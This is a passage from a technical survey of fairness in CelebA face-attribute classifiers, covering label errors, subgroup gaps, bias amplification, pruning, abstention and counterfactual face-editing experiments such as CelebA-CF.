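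Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition from 1995 to 2017. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of physical features. Software built on these assumptions is likely to misclassify transgender people and cannot correctly classify people who are neither men nor women. Keyes describes proposed uses where these errors could cause harm, such as alerting a guard when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one population are themselves discrimination, even if every system makes errors and transgender people are few.

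Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested five commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender. The services did worse on transgender people, and none could classify non-binary people correctly. CelebA doesn't record self-described gender, so it can't be used for such a test. A classifier could fail badly on transgender people and still perform equally well on images with and without the "Male" label.

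Hanna and colleagues object that researchers treat race as a fixed property of a person, when it is a product of institutions, history and relations between people. They adapt a scheme from sociology that separates several meanings of "race", each suited to different questions, and do not conclude that researchers should stop measuring it.

| Dimension | What it records | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
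| Self-classification | The category a person ticks on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | The category others assign | Discrimination, racial profiling |
| Reflected race | The category a person thinks others assign | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Discrimination, health care provision |

The best defence of labels like "Male" is that, for some questions about discrimination, perceived group membership is the right thing to measure and self-description could be the wrong one. An employer who discriminates against women acts on whether someone looks or sounds like a woman, and a face classifier has only the picture to go on.

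The defence is valid but limited, and it requires researchers to state whose perception they are using. Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own identity affects how they assign race to others. CelebA's labels record the perceptions of 50 young adults in one country, which may differ from those of an employer or a police officer in another. The defence also does not support claims about how well a classifier serves women in general, because those claims include women whom strangers take for men.

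### What wrong group labels do to a gap

Suppose a study is about gender as people describe it themselves, and some "Male" labels are wrong by that standard. Let $r_1$ be the true rate of some outcome for men, such as the true positive rate, and $r_0$ the rate for women. A share $a$ of the people labelled men are women, and a share $b$ of those labelled women are men. If the mistakes are independent of the classifier's answers within each true group, each measured rate is a mixture of the two true ones:

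$$\tilde r_1 = (1-a)\,r_1 + a\,r_0, \qquad \tilde r_0 = (1-b)\,r_0 + b\,r_1$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde r_1 - \tilde r_0 = (1-a-b)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

As long as $a$ and $b$, the shares of each labelled group that belong in the other, add up to less than one, wrong labels make a gap look smaller than it is but can't create one where none exists. If the true rates are 70% and 90% and a tenth of each labelled group belongs in the other, the measured rates are 72% and 88%, so the measured gap is 16 points instead of 20. Worst-group accuracy also looks too high, because mislabelled people from the better-served group raise the other group's average.

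The audits give rough values for $a$ and $b$, although the auditors judged by appearance and not by identity. (For "Young", the two shares refer to people labelled young and people labelled not young.)

| Labels | $a$ | $b$ | A 20-point gap reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Male", 2022 audit | 4.2% | 0.2% | 19.1 |
| Example above | 10% | 10% | 16.0 |
| "Young", 2020 audit | 48% | 2% | 10.0 |

For "Male" the effect is small, while for "Young" it could halve a gap, though that audit's sample was small.

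The equal-opportunity gap depends on the error rates among images with the target attribute, which can be much higher than the overall rates. The training set has 68,261 images labelled "Male", and 4.2% of them is about 2,900. If these all show women who are blond as often as other women in CelebA, about 700 of them are blond. Those 700 would be about half of the 1,387 images recorded as blond men, so the measured gap between blond women and blond men would be only about half the true gap.

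This is closer to a worst case than to an estimate, because women whom labellers mistake for men may well be blond less often than other women, and the 2020 audit found no mistakes among 50 "Male" labels. The 2022 audit could not settle the question because a random sample of 500 images labelled "Male" contains only about ten blond ones. Relabelling all 1,749 images labelled as blond men in the dataset would settle it.

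The independence assumption can also fail, and correcting the gap with the formula can then make the estimate worse. For example, a classifier might find 90% of smiles on faces that look female to the labellers and 70% on faces that look male, whatever the person's gender. The gap between the labelled groups is 20 points, because the labels and the classifier both depend on appearance. If the data has equal numbers of women and men, and a tenth of each look like the other gender to the labellers, the classifier finds 88% of women's smiles and 72% of men's, a gap of 16 points. Dividing the measured 20 points by 0.8 to correct for the wrong labels would give 25, which is further from the true gap.

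### Groups formed by several attributes

A classifier can perform equally well on average for women and men, and for light-skinned and dark-skinned people, but worse for some combinations of gender and skin tone. For example, the four combinations might be equally common, with accuracy of 100% for light-skinned women and dark-skinned men but 80% for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. Accuracy would then be 90% for women, for men, and for each skin tone, so the difference would appear only when accuracy was measured separately for each combination.

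Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, defined groups by combining "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male", with "Heavy Makeup" as the target. The "Eyeglasses" label is fairly accurate, which makes it convenient for testing whether a method can handle several attributes. It is less useful as evidence about discrimination, because few people worry about unfair treatment of those who wear glasses. "Chubby" is closer to a real form of prejudice, but who counts as chubby is a matter of opinion.

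With $k$ yes/no protected attributes and a yes/no target, there are $2^{k+1}$ subgroups. The average subgroup halves in size with each added attribute, and the rare ones shrink much faster. The table is based on the official test set and on the assumption that one in fifteen blond men wears glasses and one in fifteen of those is chubby. The last column is the standard error, in percentage points, of an accuracy of 50% measured on the subgroup.

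| Protected attributes | Subgroups | Average size | Blond men with all the added attributes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4 | 4,990 | 180 | 3.7 |
| Male, Eyeglasses | 8 | 2,495 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Male, Eyeglasses, Chubby | 16 | 1,248 | about 1 | not meaningful |

Worst-subgroup accuracy is especially unreliable when subgroups are small. A subgroup of one image has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. With many small subgroups, at least one is likely to score badly by chance, so the measure tends to fall as researchers add attributes, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Adding attributes also increases the share of images in the wrong subgroup. If each of three protected attributes has an independent 5% label error rate, about 14% of images have at least one wrong label and are therefore misplaced.

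### Searching for groups instead of choosing them

All of these groups require somebody to decide in advance where the boundaries lie. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, kept skin colour as a continuous measurement and let a program choose the boundaries. For a chosen number of groups, it tries the possible ways of cutting the scale and keeps the one that maximises

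$$\sum_k P(\text{group } k)\,\big(P(\hat Y=1 \mid \text{group } k) - P(\hat Y=1)\big)^2$$

This sum is large when the classifier's rate of positive predictions differs greatly between the groups. Weighting by group size keeps the program from selecting just a few unusual images.

One study tested a search for skin-colour group boundaries on a ResNet-18 that predicts "Attractive", using CelebA's 84,602 images of women. With the usual four groups, split at a lightness of 60 and a hue angle of 55°, the classifier labelled only one group attractive at a clearly below-average rate. The search found two such groups. The second lay in the same corner of the colour chart as a standard group with a roughly average rate, but its boundaries were different and its rate was about 20 percentage points below average. The standard group had combined women whom the classifier rated less favourably with others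 whom it rated more favourably.

A search for the largest differences will always find some, some of which may be due to chance, so the result needs checking on other images. Shilova and colleagues applied the CelebA boundaries to FFHQ, another collection of faces. The boundaries scored 0.102 on the criterion there, compared with 0.105 for boundaries fitted to FFHQ itself and 0.082 for the standard ones. This is good evidence that the pattern is a stable property of the classifier. Other researchers can't easily repeat the analysis because the skin measurements come from a proprietary algorithm and the authors can't share them.

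Other methods do not use a protected attribute. Environment inference for invariant learning, described in Creager's thesis, starts with a classifier trained in the ordinary way. It then divides the training images into sets so that the link between the classifier's scores and the correct labels differs as much as possible between sets. If a blond-hair classifier relied on signs of femininity, one set would tend to contain blond women and dark-haired men, for whom this shortcut works, and the other would tend to contain blond men and dark-haired women, for whom it fails. A second round of training can use these sets in place of group labels.

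The search works only if the first classifier has learned the shortcut. Creager tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but misled the classifier in testing. The method matched or beat one given the true groupings when colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. When shape was the better predictor, ordinary training did well and the search failed.

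Thyagarajan and colleagues found that the CelebA images a classifier seems to get wrong are often mislabelled. Somebody therefore has to look through a set of apparent failures to find out whether the people in it have anything in common.

Two researchers had proposed replacing race with machine-made groups to avoid the official categories. Hanna and colleagues object that people would still interpret the new groups as races, and that groups designed to capture one form of inequality, such as residential segregation, may make no sense for another, such as policing. The official categories also affect how people are treated, so a study that drops them can no longer measure that treatment. These objections do not apply to searching for groups in addition to the named ones, which is how Shilova and colleagues found a gap that the standard skin-colour groups had hidden.

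## Measured gaps in ordinarily trained classifiers

The simplest fairness studies only measure the gap between women and men after ordinary training. On CelebA, the size of this gap depends heavily on the target attribute, but two teams can also get different gaps using the same target and photographs.

### Large gaps and small ones

The gap for blond hair is very large. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks to detect it, with 94.7% overall accuracy. On average, the networks missed 62.7% of blond men but only 19.1% of blond women, an equal-opportunity gap of 43.6 points. They also wrongly marked 4.1% of non-blond women as blond, compared with 0.9% of non-blond men. The overall error rate, though, was higher for women (7.2%) than for men (2.4%), because so few men in CelebA are blond.

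The gaps for Smiling are at the small end of the range. *FairLRF* (Guo, Xia and Shi, 2025) uses a VGG-11, an older convolutional design with several large final layers. The differences between women and men in true and false positive rates add up to 3.4 points. In a second score, differences of opposite sign cancel, and the two scores together imply that the larger difference is about 2.5 points and the smaller about 0.9.

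Many attributes probably have gaps between these extremes. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured average equal-opportunity gaps of about 17 to 26 points for their three classes of attribute.

A classifier can also be equally accurate for both sexes and still make quite different mistakes. Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, trained one ResNet-34 to choose between hair colours. It was right on 92.3% of men and 92.1% of women. They then compared each group's error rates with those for everybody. By their formula, the changes are relative:

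| Group | Accuracy | Change in false positive rate | Change in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92.3% | +13% | +78% |
| Women | 92.1% | +1% | +47% |
| Labelled "Young" | 92.2% | −28% | +151% |
| Not labelled "Young" | 92.1% | +146% | +0.2% |

Men and women both have a higher false negative rate than everybody together. This would be impossible for a single hair colour, since the overall rate is a weighted average of the two, but the figures appear to be averages over the colours, and each sex has colours that are rare for it. The network often missed blond hair in men, and it also tended to call men's hair grey when it wasn't.

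### How the gap follows the correlation

Blond hair and smiling differ in how closely they go with sex in the training images. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which for two yes/no labels is

$$\rho = \frac{P(Y=1,A=1)-P(Y=1)\,P(A=1)}{\sqrt{P(Y=1)\,P(Y=0)\,P(A=1)\,P(A=0)}}$$

The correlation between a target attribute and being male is 0 when the target is equally common in both sexes, and positive when it is more common in men. For blond hair, the training counts give −0.31. *FairFaceGAN* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2020) reports the same figure, along with −0.40 for "Attractive" and 0.37 for "Big Nose". It also reports 0.30 for "Bald" and 0.18 for "Bags Under Eyes", but these two values seem to be swapped. About 2% of the images are labelled "Bald", so the correlation for that label could not exceed 0.18 even if every bald person were a man.

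As that limit shows, the correlation understates how one-sided a rare attribute is. The share of "yes" images that come from one sex is often more informative, because it shows how few come from the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of this share by training an ordinary classifier on each of three equal-sized sets for "High Cheekbones", in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the "yes" images came from one sex. Average precision, in the second column, summarises accuracy over all thresholds.

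| "Yes" images from one sex | Average precision | Equal-opportunity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 94.8 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 94.1 | 31.3 |

The gap more than quadrupled while average precision fell by one point. This is much better evidence than a comparison between attributes, because only the mix of images changes, not the target or the labelling standard.

The gender mix clearly doesn't fully explain the gaps, though. Women make up 65% of the smiling images, yet the gap for smiling was far smaller than the gap for high cheekbones with an even split of women and men. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, but the attributes also differ in difficulty. A smile is usually easy to see, whereas careful annotators could not agree on who has high cheekbones.

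### Bias amplification

If 93% of blond people in the test set are women, a good classifier should find that about 93% of the people it marks as blond are women. Bias amplification is the amount by which it overshoots. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, define it, for a target more common in women, as

$$\mathrm{BA} = P(A=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1) - P(A=0 \mid Y=1)$$

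For a target more common in men, $A=1$ replaces $A=0$. A positive value means the predictions are more closely associated with sex than the true labels are.

Bias amplification can be small even when a classifier fails badly on one group. The error rates from Hooker and colleagues imply that their networks marked about 2,409 women and 137 men in the official test set as blond. Women are 94.6% of the people marked blond and 93.2% of those who are blond, so bias amplification is only 1.4 points, even though the networks missed most of the blond men. About 70 of the 137 men were not blond, and these false positives offset many of the missed blond men in the count.

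Iofinova and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on all 40 attributes at once. The table shows results for 12 of the attributes, averaged over five runs. The correlations follow from the attribute frequencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues list.

| Attribute | Main sex among "yes" images | Correlation with "Male" | Accuracy | Bias amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy Hair | 81% women | −0.32 | 81.8% | 4.7 |
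| Pointy Nose | 75% women | −0.21 | 74.3% | 4.5 |
| Chubby | 88% men | 0.23 | 95.3% | 4.3 |
| Oval Face | 68% women | −0.13 | 71.6% | 4.2 |
| Big Nose | 75% men | 0.37 | 82.8% | 3.3 |
| Blond Hair | 94% women | −0.31 | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| Arched Eyebrows | 92% women | −0.41 | 82.3% | 2.3 |
| Wearing Earrings | 97% women | −0.38 | 89.7% | 1.6 |
| Eyeglasses | 80% men | 0.20 | 99.6% | 0.2 |
| Attractive | 77% women | −0.40 | 80.5% | 0.0 |
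| Smiling | 65% women | −0.14 | 92.3% | −0.2 |
| High Cheekbones | 72% women | −0.26 | 86.3% | −0.4 |

Bias amplification does not consistently rise with an attribute's correlation with gender. "Oval Face" has one of the weakest correlations in the table and one of the highest amplifications. Part of the reason is that amplification is limited for attributes that one gender already dominates. Women make up 97% of the people with earrings, so amplification there can't exceed about 3 points. Amplification also depends on how hard an attribute is to predict. Iofinova and colleagues note that the attributes with the most amplification tend to have low accuracy and uncertain predictions.

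An example shows why uncertainty would have this effect. In the training set, about 33% of women and 22% of men have the "Oval Face" label. If a face has a shape that is 2.5 times as common among faces labelled oval as among the rest, Bayes' rule gives a 55% probability that it has the label if it is a woman's and 41% if it is a man's. A network that minimises average error should therefore predict the label for the woman but not for the man, although their faces have the same shape. With eyeglasses, the visual evidence is so strong that sex makes no difference to the prediction. "Attractive" doesn't fit this explanation, since it is hard to predict and strongly correlated with sex but shows no amplification.

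Ramaswamy and colleagues used a related version of the amplification measure, which averaged 2.3 points for attributes that the labellers judged by different standards for each sex, 2.1 for inconsistently labelled attributes and 0.3 for the rest. Those remaining attributes still had an average equal-opportunity gap of 16.7 points, so low amplification is weak evidence that a classifier works equally well for both sexes.

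Bias amplification also depends on how many attributes a network learns. When Iofinova and colleagues trained separate networks for single attributes instead of one network for all 40, amplification rose from about 4 to 15 points for "Oval Face" and from about 3 to 11 for "Big Nose", although the single-attribute networks were generally more accurate. Adding "Male" as a second target did not reduce amplification, so the benefit of joint training seems to come from learning many features of the face. Most fairness studies train on one target, so their figures may overstate the amplification in a network that predicts all 40.

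### Compressed networks

Developers often shrink a network before they put it on a phone or another small device. One common method is pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Hooker and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights in their blond-hair networks over the course of training, and overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. They conclude that compression amplifies bias, mainly on the basis of relative changes. Men's false positive rate rose by 50%, for example, and women's by 6%. The absolute rates are less clear-cut:

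| | Unpruned | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Gap, in points | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| Non-blond men marked blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Non-blond women marked blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Gap, in points | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Younger blond people missed | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older blond people missed | 24.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap, in points | 3.1 | 4.6 |

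Pruning made the networks worse for both sexes. The gaps between women and men narrowed slightly, because accuracy fell more for women than for men on blond hair and less on other hair. Only the age gap widened. The results therefore don't support the claim that pruning widened the gap between women and men. They do support the claim that pruning does hidden damage, since overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points while the share of blond people the networks missed rose by 5 to 8 points.

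Iofinova and colleagues pruned more carefully, training for longer and removing the smallest weights in the whole network, where Hooker and colleagues had pruned each layer separately. Accuracy over all 40 attributes rose from 90.4% to 91.3% at 95% pruning and was still 91.1% at 99.5%. Average bias amplification for "Male" rose from 1.7 points to 2.4 at 95% pruning and 4.0 at 99.5%. For "Oval Face" it reached 17 points. Networks trained on a single attribute hardly changed, but their amplification was already high before pruning.

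The pruned networks were less certain of their answers, with the share of predictions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 rising from 14% to 28%. They also gave the rarer answer less and less often. Iofinova and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold for each attribute until the share of "yes" answers matched the true share on the validation set. Although they used the same threshold for both sexes, this almost eliminated the amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. In the oval-face example, a threshold of 40% would give the woman and the man the same answer.

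Guo and colleagues tried another kind of compression on their smiling classifier, approximating a large weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. This made the network about a third smaller, and the summed gap stayed at 3.4 points. Smiling is easy to classify and the compression was mild, so this result doesn't conflict with the damage that heavy pruning did elsewhere.

### Classifiers that may abstain

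A classifier can be set to abstain when its confidence is low, leaving the photograph for a person to label. This usually raises average accuracy, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that it can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. Detecting this requires measuring accuracy separately for each group.

The analysis uses the margin $m$, which is the classifier's confidence with a plus sign when the answer is right and a minus sign when it is wrong. If the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, its accuracy on those answers is

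$$\frac{P(m \geq \tau)}{P(|m| \geq \tau)}$$

Abstaining helps a group only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each subgroup:

| | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but unsure | Wrong and sure | Accuracy, always answering | Accuracy, answering only when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 92% |
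| Blond men | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 25% |

The gap grows from 40 to 67 points. The classifier also gives no answer for 60% of images of men and 35% of images of women, and the paper leaves the fairness of that difference for later work.

According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a classifier's accuracy when it never abstains is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will become when it can abstain. Abstention worked well for classifiers that were already equally accurate on all groups, but a blond-hair classifier trained in the ordinary way is far from equally accurate.

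### Repeated runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different networks. Over the five runs of Iofinova and colleagues, accuracy for "Gray Hair" had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while bias amplification averaged 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the amplification in two runs would differ by more than a point about half the time. For "Pale Skin", amplification averaged 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, so one run could easily show none.

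Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of compression to separate the effect of compression from this noise. But their table of error rates gives averages over ten networks without a measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether a change of two or three points in the gap is real.

Error bars in this literature do not always include variation between training runs. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues report an average gap of 16.7 ± 5.0 points, but they calculated the margin by resampling the test images, which does not measure how much the gap would vary if the model were retrained.

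### Four explanations for the same gap

The high miss rate for blond men has at least four possible causes, and the error rates alone can't tell them apart.

The training set may contain too few blond men for the network to learn what their hair looks like. Many of the men labelled blond may not be blond. Blond men may also be harder to recognise as blond, for instance because their hair is shorter and fills less of the picture. The network may also be using signs of sex, such as make-up or a beard, as evidence about hair colour.

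The usual CelebA crop cuts off neckties. When Iofinova and colleagues trained the same design on uncropped photographs, amplification of the link between neckties and age fell from 4.6 points to 0.9, so most of that bias had come from hiding the necktie.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how readily a network learns sex compared with other attributes. They trained a classifier on images in which two attributes were either both present or both absent, so it could use either one as a cue. They then tested it on images with all four combinations to see which attribute it had learned, and repeated the experiment with training images that had exactly one of the two. Sex was easier to learn than every other attribute they tried except eyeglasses and hats, while "Young" was harder than most. These results make it plausible that a classifier would rely on sex, but they don't show that a particular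 blond-hair classifier does.

The high-cheekbones experiment goes furthest in narrowing down the cause of the gap. The gap rose from 7 points to 31 while the labels and the kind of face stayed the same, so wrong labels and difficult faces can't easily explain the increase. But as one sex's share of the "yes" images rose, the other sex had fewer examples and sex also became a better cue. To separate these two causes, researchers have to change the signs of sex in a photograph while leaving the target attribute alone.

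## Experiments that edit the face

Editing a photograph is a direct way to test whether a classifier uses signs of sex. Researchers take a picture of a blond woman, give her a heavier jaw and some stubble, leave her hair alone and run the classifier on both versions. If nothing else differs and the answer changes, the edit must have caused the change. The edited copy is a counterfactual image, and a classifier whose answers never change under such edits is "counterfactually fair". The usual score is the share of $N$ pairs in which the answer changes, where $x_i'$ is the edited copy of photograph $x_i$:

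$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{Y}(x_i') \neq \hat{Y}(x_i)\big]$$

The score only compares the classifier's predictions with each other, so errors in CelebA's target labels don't affect it. But it is reliable only if the edit doesn't also change the target attribute or anything else in the image.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues tested a smile classifier on edited faces in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019). They trained a face generator on CelebA and altered one attribute at a time by changing the numbers the generator turns into a face. In *Gender Slopes* (2020), Joo and Kärkkäinen object that these numbers mix gender with age and other cues, so it is hard to change one alone. Their editor separates gender from the face's other features, and they paste only the edited facial skin back into the photograph,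 leaving the hair and background unchanged. They tested the edited photographs on image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. As faces became more feminine or masculine, the services' occupation labels shifted roughly in line with real gender gaps in jobs such as nursing and science.

### Matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, explain why gaps between groups measured on ordinary photographs can mislead. They trained two ResNet-50 networks to classify gender, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, and tested them on portraits of members of parliament. Both did worst on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so errors caused by short hair would look as if dark skin caused them.

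To separate the two, they generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Human ratings of 5,000 generated faces gave them a direction $n_j$ in the generator's list of numbers for each attribute $j$. Moving along the hair-length direction at first also made faces more masculine, because the directions overlapped. With two attributes, the fix is to subtract the overlap:

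$$\tilde{n}_1 = n_1 - \frac{n_1 \cdot n_2}{n_2 \cdot n_2}\, n_2$$

A step along $\tilde{n}_1$ leaves the predicted rating for the second attribute unchanged. People also rated the finished faces, and the analysis used those ratings instead of the attribute values the generator was meant to produce.

On the matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while short hair raised errors for women. These results suggest reducing errors by adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training set, whereas the portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women.

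The result for skin tone is less secure than the one for hair. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which could have helped the classifiers on dark-skinned women. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis couldn't adjust for them. The generator also gave some men beards along with longer hair, which may be why long hair didn't raise errors for men. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied the same approach to three face-recognition models and did find lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces.

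### CelebA-CF

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited photographs from CelebA's official test set, because artificial faces can't show how a flip rate relates to the gaps measured on CelebA's own photographs. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions, here "turn the woman into a man" and the reverse. A diffusion model is a network that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps.

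The experiment edited 720 photographs, 180 from each of the four subgroups defined by blond hair and sex. The whole test set has only 180 blond men, so a larger balanced sample was impossible.

Five annotators then judged every pair. Their guidelines listed nine features that the edit could change: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin, brow ridge, cheekbones, lips and hairline. The 230 pairs that at least three annotators accepted were kept. The annotators rejected 57% of the edited women and 80% of the edited men, which left about 155 pairs that start from a woman and 72 that start from a man. Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs and found that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of them, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0%.

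The resulting set is called CelebA-CF. Jung and colleagues also made LFW-CF, which has 144 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and uses smiling as the target.

### Consistent answers with unequal errors

An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 changed its answer about blond hair on 10.26% of the CelebA-CF pairs. The classifier therefore does use signs of sex, one of the four possible explanations for its poor results on blond men. But its equalized-odds gap on the full test set, measured here as the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates between the sexes, was 47.10 points. Even if every changed answer involved a blond person, and blond people made up half the pairs, the edit would have changed only about a fifth of the answers for them, so most of the gap probably has another source.

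Jung and colleagues next trained classifiers to give the same answer to both versions of a face. They edited the training photographs in the same way, without filtering them, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| f(x_i) - f(x_i') \big\|^2$$

$f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$ before it is converted to a probability. The penalty is zero when both images in every pair produce the same output. The table compares training with this penalty to other training methods, showing the mean ± standard deviation over four runs.

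| Training method | Accuracy | Flip rate | Equalized-odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 ± 5.57 |
| Ordinary, with edited copies added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 ± 2.57 |
| Consistency penalty | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 ± 1.71 |
| Reweighting the training images | 95.16% | 5.50% | 24.21 ± 1.76 |
| Matching the groups' features, with edited copies added | 93.78% | 3.87% | 14.36 ± 4.39 |
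| Distillation (described below) | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 ± 1.30 |

The consistency penalty removed three quarters of the flips, but the gap rose by about four points. That rise could be chance, given the spread between runs. It is much clearer that the penalty did not shrink the gap, since a classifier that almost ignored the edited features still had a gap of about 50 points between real women and men.

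The reverse can also happen, as on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the ordinary smile classifier had a gap of only 7.66 points but changed its answer on 18.06% of the edited pairs. Some of those changes may be correct, because the editor sometimes alters the mouth. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a group average, but a flip rate still counts them.

Earlier work on tabular data had suggested the opposite. Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) concluded, as their title states, that *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies the causal structures under which counterfactual fairness implies particular group measures. Jung and colleagues argue that photographs lack the structure needed for it to imply equalized odds. Sex in a table is a recorded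 fact that no other column causes, whereas in a photograph it is a set of visible features, which can share causes with other visible features such as hairstyle.

### How hair length can carry the gap

The paper's theorem concerns a trait $G$ that is correlated with the visible signs of sex but not caused by them. The example is hair length, since having a beard does not cause short hair. An editor that changes only the signs of sex does not change hair length, so a classifier can rely on hair length without its prediction ever changing under the edit.

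Let $X_Y$ be the part of the picture that shows the target, here hair colour, and $X_G$ the part that shows hair length. Let $q(X_Y, X_G)$ be the probability that the classifier answers "blond". If the classifier is counterfactually fair, the theorem limits its equal-opportunity gap:

$$\big|\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1\big| \;\le\; \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y=1)\, \max_{X_G,\,X_G'} \big| q(X_Y,X_G) - q(X_Y,X_G') \big|$$

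The same limit holds for false positives with $Y=0$ in place of $Y=1$, so the two limits together bound the equalized-odds gap. The right-hand side is the most that changing hair length could shift the classifier's output, averaged over shades of blond.

The proof starts from the fact that a counterfactually fair classifier ignores the signs of sex, so its answer depends only on hair colour and hair length. The theorem also assumes that blond hair looks the same on women and men, and on long-haired and short-haired people. The two true positive rates can then differ only because women and men have different mixes of hair length. If each blond woman is paired with a blond man whose hair is the same shade, the probability of a "blond" answer differs within a pair by no more than the maximum in the formula, so the averages can't differ by more either.

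Suppose such a classifier correctly labels 90% of blond people with long hair and 30% of those with short hair. Suppose also that 90% of blond women but only 10% of blond men have long hair. The classifier then correctly labels 84% of blond women ($0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 30$) and 36% of blond men ($0.1 \times 90 + 0.9 \times 30$). The gap is 48 points, within the theorem's limit of 60, and the flip rate is zero.

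The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap. If women and men had the same mix of hair lengths, the gap would be zero however much the classifier relied on hair length. The theorem also makes a strong assumption about blond hair, which fails if blond hair is harder to recognise on men or if labellers called different shades blond on men and on women. In either case, a classifier that ignored both sex and hair length could still have a gap.

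### The hair-length test

To test the explanation on CelebA, Jung and colleagues changed the hair length in 40 photographs from each subgroup. They painted over each photograph by hand, using hair-coloured strokes to lengthen the hair and background-coloured strokes to shorten it. A second diffusion editor then turned the painted photograph into a realistic image.

| Training method | Answers changed by the hair edit | About how many of 160 |
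|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.27% | 24 |
| Consistency penalty | 20.37% | 33 |
| Distillation | 10.85% | 17 |

The order matches that of the gaps. Jung and colleagues suggest that the consistency penalty made the network replace one shortcut with another. The increase is suggestive at best, because ordinary training and the penalty differ by only eight or nine photographs. Cutting hair short also leaves less blond hair visible, so some answers may have changed for that reason rather than because the network treats long hair as a sign of femininity.

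Hair length may not be the only such trait. A simple classifier using the consistency-trained network's internal features predicted hat-wearing with 73% accuracy and the presence of a fringe with 68%, compared with 65% for long hair. All three traits are strongly associated with sex.

The team also built an artificial test in which it could set the correlation, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. Grainy noise stood in for sex, and altered contrast stood in for hair length. When the two went together in 80% of images, the consistency penalty cut the flip rate from 17.90% to 2.05%, but the average gap rose from 27.46 to 33.23 points. The penalty did worse on the gap as the correlation grew, as one would expect from the theorem.

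### Distillation

If the consistency penalty makes a network lean harder on hair length, one remedy is to tie it to a network that leans on it less. In knowledge distillation, a new network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Jung and colleagues used the ordinarily trained classifier as the teacher. For each pair they averaged the teacher's internal features for the original and the edited face, and trained the student to match that average on both:

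$$t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f^T(x_i) + f^T(x_i')\big), \qquad L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\big\|f(x_i)-t_i\big\|^2 + \big\|f(x_i')-t_i\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $f^T$ denotes the teacher's features and $f$ the student's. Both versions share one target, so the student learns to treat them alike. Since that target comes from the teacher, it also limits how much the student can increase its reliance on hair. The full loss is the usual cross-entropy plus $\mu L_{\text{dist}} + \lambda L_{\text{cons}}$, where $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set the weights of the two added terms.

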